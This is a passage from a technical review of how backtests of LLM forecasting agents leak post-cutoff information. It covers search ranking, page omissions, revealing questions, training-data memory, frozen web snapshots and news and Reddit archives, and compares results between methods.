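| Qwen3-32B | 0.256 | 0.200 |

The models trained on date-limited searches had better Brier scores at both sizes, although 0.255 is still slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. On FutureX, they did better on the two harder levels but had no consistent advantage on the two easier ones.

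The searches suggest why. With unrestricted access, the dates in Kimi's queries for a question typically spanned 123 days, because it could go straight to news of the outcome. With date limits, they spanned 365 days as it looked for history and trends. The small models learned the same habits. But the date-limited Kimi also had extra instructions and made 11.0 tool calls per question instead of 5.5, so the small models may have benefited from more thorough examples as well as from fewer leaks.

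In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model with reinforcement learning, and their leaks were in the questions. A language model had written the questions from news articles and sometimes gave away the answer in the background text. When the team left these hints in, training made the forecasting model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to rely on them. The team retrieved articles from fixed monthly collections of news instead of using live search.

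Training can also teach a model the outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses each question only once and in date order, because on a second pass the model already knows what happened. Order matters even on a single pass. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and is then asked who will win the primaries. A model's earlier knowledge can also distort the rewards. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which audits training tasks for AI agents, describes a cricket-betting task in which bets won 61.8% of the time, against 57.5% for a well-calibrated market. It describes the gap as consistent with the model knowing the results from its original training.

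Afifi and colleagues kept live search in their training and filtered its results in three stages. The harness blocks prediction-market sites, removes results and individual lines with later dates, and has Claude Haiku judge what remains. They did not train a version without these filters, so the benefit is unknown. But the team chose test questions on which the market was undecided, and neither their trained model (0.254) nor Claude Opus 4.5 (0.256) beat a constant forecast of 50% on them. Both would probably have scored much better if many answers had got through the filters.

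The filter also seems to have changed how the model searches. Training cut its average number of search attempts per question from 3.8 to 2.25, partly because it learned to stop repeating searches that came back empty or filtered. This saves effort in a backtest where the harness withholds many pages, but it could make the forecaster stop searching too soon on live questions, where the harness withholds nothing.

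## Leaks that lie outside the text, and frozen copies of the web

Even a perfect content filter would not keep all post-cutoff information from the forecaster. The forecaster can pick it up from the choice and order of the results, what a page omits, the question, or its own training. An evaluator can prevent some of these leaks by saving copies of web pages before anyone knows the outcome and having the forecaster search those copies.

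### The order of the results

Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it is just one institution in a very large city and became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6", limited to before 2020, returned an article on the Electoral College. Few people would have connected the two before 6 January 2021, when rioters stormed the Capitol as Congress met to count the electoral votes.

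Both searches may have returned genuinely old text. The date limit restricts the pages, but the search engine still ranks them with its current algorithm, which may reflect what people have since found important. Paleka and colleagues present this as a strong hypothesis, since nobody outside Google can run the 2018 version for comparison.

Suppose a trade magazine reported in January 2026 that the bridge's contractor had bought a fast-setting concrete. Hardly anyone read the article until the bridge reopened in June, when newspapers credited the concrete and linked to the article. A search in November might rank it first. It was all public before the 2 March cutoff, so a content filter should keep it. But someone searching in March would probably never have found it, and ranking it first encourages the forecaster to give it weight.

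Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with simple word counts or older language models, but concede that the results may be much worse. Wang and colleagues rank their stored pages with BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages higher when they use the query's words often, and gives rare words more weight. They calculate how rare each word is using only documents from before the cutoff, because otherwise a word that became common in later news would change the ranking of older pages.

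### What is missing from a page

A page can reveal an outcome by omitting something. The CNN timeline that revealed there had been no war between the United States and Iran ran from 1951 to 2025, so a filter could have rejected it for its recent entries. A deletion is harder to catch. Suppose the county keeps a web page of closed bridges, and a clerk removes one bridge's entry on 19 June. In November, a forecaster sees a page that lists three other bridges, all closed before 2 March. No sentence on it is newer than the cutoff, but the missing entry shows that the bridge has reopened. A filter could detect this only by comparing the page with an earlier copy.

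Missing search results can also mislead a forecaster. If a model works out that it is really November, it may take the lack of reports that the bridge reopened as evidence that it stayed closed, even though the harness has removed those reports. Wang and colleagues therefore tell models that a search for the outcome "will find nothing, because it has not occurred yet". Their page-reading tool also gives the same error message for a withheld page as for a broken link. However, they ran the GPT models in OpenAI software that adds the date of the run to the model's instructions, so those models could tell that the forecast date had already passed.

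### The question itself

A forecaster that knows it is in a backtest can sometimes deduce the answer from the question. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 backtest, which uses only resolved questions, the answer must be "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. They recommend using only questions that would have resolved by now whatever the answer.

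Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use such shortcuts to answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. To avoid them, Wang and colleagues look for events that were still pending on the cutoff date and set numerical thresholds by a fixed rule. However, the language models that wrote some of their first questions, including those on sport and health, could still find outcomes by searching the open web.

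The cutoff date can also be wrong for the question, as with OracleProto's question about the Monaco Grand Prix. Ma and colleagues leave a one-day margin before the recorded resolution date, which works only if the answer became public on that date. Here the recorded date was one day late, which cancelled the margin.

A longer interval would give more protection but make every question harder. Checking when each answer first became public would be better. A filter that receives the answer, like the one in *Agentic Time Machine*, would have dropped the race report that named the top three drivers.

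### What the model learned in training

Choosing questions that resolve after a model's stated training cutoff only partly guards against parametric knowledge. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the model contains no later information. A date may cover only the main training run and not the user feedback that developers add later. The hidden instructions in a commercial product can also contain newer facts. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude chatbot reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

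A safer limit is the model's release date, since its weights cannot contain anything that happened afterwards, but a new model then has few resolved questions to answer. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested came out after the 1 July cutoff, so the team checked for remembered outcomes by having them forecast without search. The best scored 55.0 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50, so none appeared to remember many outcomes.

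#### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

A common test for remembered outcomes compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and the evaluator suspects leakage if the model does much better on the older ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied a version of this test to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have learned the answers from training, but four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions and failed the test.

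Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency. A model legitimately knows more about the situation shortly after its cutoff than a year later. They write the observed error *m* as the honest error *m*₀ minus the benefit of leakage *L*:

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*

We can learn only *m* from the scores. If a model's mean Brier score on the older questions is 0.15, its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1, so leakage could have improved it by anywhere from 0 to 0.85. Adding more questions would not narrow that range.

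Even partial memory can distort a score. Suppose a model with no memory of the news would give the bridge a 30% chance of reopening, but a vague memory moves its forecast halfway to the correct answer, to 65%. Its Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.1225, which is 75% of the improvement it would get from remembering the outcome perfectly. In general, a memory that moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth gives a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the full improvement.

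Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest. One method uses the model's known training cutoff. Forecasting skill should change gradually over time, but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there indicates leakage. The other method compares the model with one that could not have learned any of the answers. Li and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 give a rough example. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 on questions its training covered and 0.23 on newer ones, a difference of 0.094. GPT-5.1's training covered neither set, and its scores differed by only 0.006. The gap between those two differences, 0.088, is an estimate of the leakage, provided that both models' scores would have changed by the same amount without it.

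With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage at a training cutoff among the leading models they examined. They found no significant leakage in five models that the simple comparison would have flagged. Leakage is still possible in those five, because a blurred cutoff makes the jump smaller.

FutureSearch ran several indirect checks for leaked outcomes on Claude Opus 5, whose stated cutoff of May 2026 was close to the dates of the company's questions. The model could not name the winners of any of five events from that May, such as the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest. Its lead over other models was also no larger on questions that resolved soon after its training ended. FutureSearch found no leaks but acknowledges that more recent knowledge of the news may have helped the model search.

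### Saving pages while the question is open

Frozen snapshots deal with the pages themselves. For the bridge question, an evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. On 2 March, research programs search the web for anything relevant and save the text of each page.
2. The evaluator waits until the question resolves on 20 June.
3. In November, the forecaster searches the saved pages and has no access to the live web.

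The saved newspaper article has its original photo caption, and its related-articles box shows only headlines from March or earlier. The saved copy of the county's list still includes the bridge. Nobody has to find the later changes, because the copies were made before them.

Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Bench to the Future* for hundreds of questions, each with tens of thousands of saved pages. They report results comparable to those of forecasts made on the live internet before the questions resolved. The same company, FutureSearch, later produced a larger successor, which Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. It has 1,417 questions asked in October 2025, with an average of about 10,100 pages each.

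Even a set of 10,000 pages may lack the important one. Claude Opus 4.6 made eight forecasts on each of 200 questions that had proved difficult in earlier tests. On 89 of those questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Liptay and colleagues cannot tell how often the cause was the absence of decisive information, poor judgment by the model, or an unlikely outcome.

#### What RetroSearch freezes

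The forecasters reach these pages through RetroSearch, a tool that imitates Google. According to FutureSearch, it handles each query in five steps:

1. It runs the query on the live web.
2. It looks up each result in its own database and other archives.
3. It removes the results for which it has no saved copy.
4. A language model writes new snippets from the saved text.
5. It returns the remaining results in Google's format.

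RetroSearch takes its snippets from old page text, but the order of its results comes from a present-day search. If newspapers made the article about fast-setting concrete famous in June, RetroSearch could put it first in a search set to the previous November. El Lahib and colleagues note that the tool's developers acknowledge this bias.

The live search also affects how many pages the forecaster gets. If eight of the first ten results for "bridge reopen" are reports from June, RetroSearch has no copies of them and may return only two. Wang and colleagues add that the same query can return different results from run to run.

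#### Why each set of pages has a short life

A snapshot collected for one set of questions stops being useful once new models have been trained on the answers. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, with a stated cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. Saved pages can't prevent this, so FutureSearch has to keep producing new sets, the third of which has 2,386 questions. It has to collect the pages while the questions are open, so it can't later build a set for a month it missed.

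### Archives that do not depend on the question

Other teams use large, general-purpose collections of dated text. The forecaster can then research any question whose cutoff falls within the period the collection covers.

| | Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim* | Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | News | Reddit | News and Wikipedia |
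| Size | 7.4 million articles | 18.3 million posts and comments | 20.1 million news pages, 684 Wikipedia articles |
| Period | January 2023 to March 2026 | January 2024 to January 2026 | September 2025 to June 2026 for news |
| Ranking | Keywords and a language model | A language model | Keywords |

Both news collections come from Common Crawl, a project that continuously copies news sites. Wikipedia stores every past version of its articles, so Wang and colleagues take the last version before the cutoff.

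FutureSim replays events one day at a time. Its forecasters can search about 7.1 million articles on the first day, and another 244,000 arrive over the next three months. The forecasters can also run programs and open files, so the harness has to block access to the internet and to folders of articles from later days. Goel and colleagues chose a stored collection of articles after finding problems with Brave's date filter.

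The new articles were useful without any leaks from live search. GPT-5.5's top answer was correct for 24.8% of the questions when the model received them, and for 17.9% when the collection stayed as it was on the first day. The collection has no social media posts, and Goel and colleagues suggest this as one reason the model's forecasts lagged slightly behind a betting market on Nepal's next prime minister.

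By contrast, Hindcast covers only public posts from 20 Reddit communities. Whichever tool the forecaster uses, the database checks that each post was created before the cutoff. Because the check uses creation time, its guarantee depends on the archive having copied the post before anyone edited it. Ye and colleagues say the monthly archives captured posts at posting time.

FutureSim and Hindcast rank results partly with a language model that converts texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A model trained after the cutoff could connect "Wuhan" with virology even when it searches only old posts. The risk is small here because both teams use Qwen models from 2025 and most of the simulated dates are later. It would be larger for a question with a simulated date in early 2024.

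#### How Hindcast chose its questions

Hindcast's choice of questions depended on their outcomes, even if its archive contains no later posts. Ye and colleagues started with 3,427 betting markets that had resolved "yes" or "no". A language model searched Reddit for evidence on each one and compared what it found with the outcome. The team kept only markets where earlier posts strongly supported the winning side, then balanced them by outcome and subject, which left 216.

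The rule was meant to exclude events that Reddit had barely discussed, but it also excludes events on which Reddit was confidently wrong. A forecaster that simply trusts the posts will therefore do better on this set than on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues object that the set favours questions the archive already answers.

Search improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, and the selection probably accounts for part of that gain. But on entertainment questions, mostly about which song would top the Billboard chart, search changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Most songs never reach number one, but the models treated fans' excitement as evidence that a song would.

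Ye and colleagues write that new markets can keep resolving against the same frozen archive. But the archive ends on 31 January 2026, so research on later markets would rely on increasingly old posts until someone extends the archive.

### Web archives

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores copies of web pages and the time of each capture. If it captured the bridge article on 25 February, the text in that copy was public by then, whatever date the newspaper prints on it. The text may have appeared earlier, but a backtest needs only the latest date by which it must have been public. A missing capture doesn't show that the text was unpublished, since the archive may never have visited the page or may have visited it too late.

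The evaluator has to check the date of the copy that the archive returns, because a request for 2 March may return the nearest capture, which could be from July. Pages also consist of separate files, so the archive may have saved an article in February but its box of related headlines in July. The software that displays the page can combine the two into a page that never existed, with a capture date that is correct only for the article. A harness can avoid this by taking text only from the main file, or by checking the capture time of every part.

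Finding the right page is also difficult. A forecaster can look up a known address, but if a live search engine supplies the addresses, the selection reflects its present-day ranking. A search system built for the archive has its own biases. Samar, Traub and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying retrieval bias in Web archive search*, explain that archives usually contain several versions of a page, and that full-text search can make some documents easier to find than others. El Lahib and colleagues suggest the Wayback Machine as a possible remedy for leaks but did not test it.

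### How the methods compare

| | Pages saved for each question | General archive | Wayback Machine | Filtered live search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Wildman and colleagues | Goel and colleagues | None tested here | *Agentic Time Machine* |
| Later text on old pages | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, except in parts captured later | Some gets through |
| Present-day ranking | Remains with RetroSearch | Avoidable | Remains if live search supplies the addresses | Remains |
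| Coverage | Pages found while the question was open | Chosen sources only | Pages captured in time | Widest |
| Same results when repeated | Not always | Yes | Yes, for a chosen capture | No |
| New cutoff dates | Only with advance collection | Any date covered | Any date with captures | Any past date |

None of these methods removes what the model learned in training or repairs a question that gives away its answer.

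Wang and colleagues compared two of the methods, their stored archive and live search screened by a language model, by having eight models forecast the same questions with each. The table gives each method's average gain over forecasting without search, in Brier Index points.

| Subject | Archive | Screened live search |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Technology | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Health | 2.3 | 6.2 |
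| Culture | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Finance | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Economy | 3.7 | 3.4 |

The archive did well on questions about finance and the economy, which the news covers closely. It did worse on questions about whether a company would release a product or a regulator would approve a drug, probably because the best evidence was on the organisations' own sites. Each subject had few questions, though, and health was the only one in which the difference between the two methods was statistically clear.

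On the 233 questions that every model answered under all conditions, screened live search led by an average of 0.92 points. That lead includes the benefit of pages missing from the archive, plus any help from undetected leaks and present-day ranking. Leaks can't have raised these scores by much, unless the screen also lowered them by wrongly withholding pages. However, the cutoff was only a few months old, and pages and rankings have had far longer to change since 2021.

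Wang and colleagues also gave the models both sources at once, which did not clearly improve on either source alone. When a model's three scores on a question differed, the forecast made with both sources was the best of the three 32% of the time and the worst 32% of the time, about what would be expected by chance.
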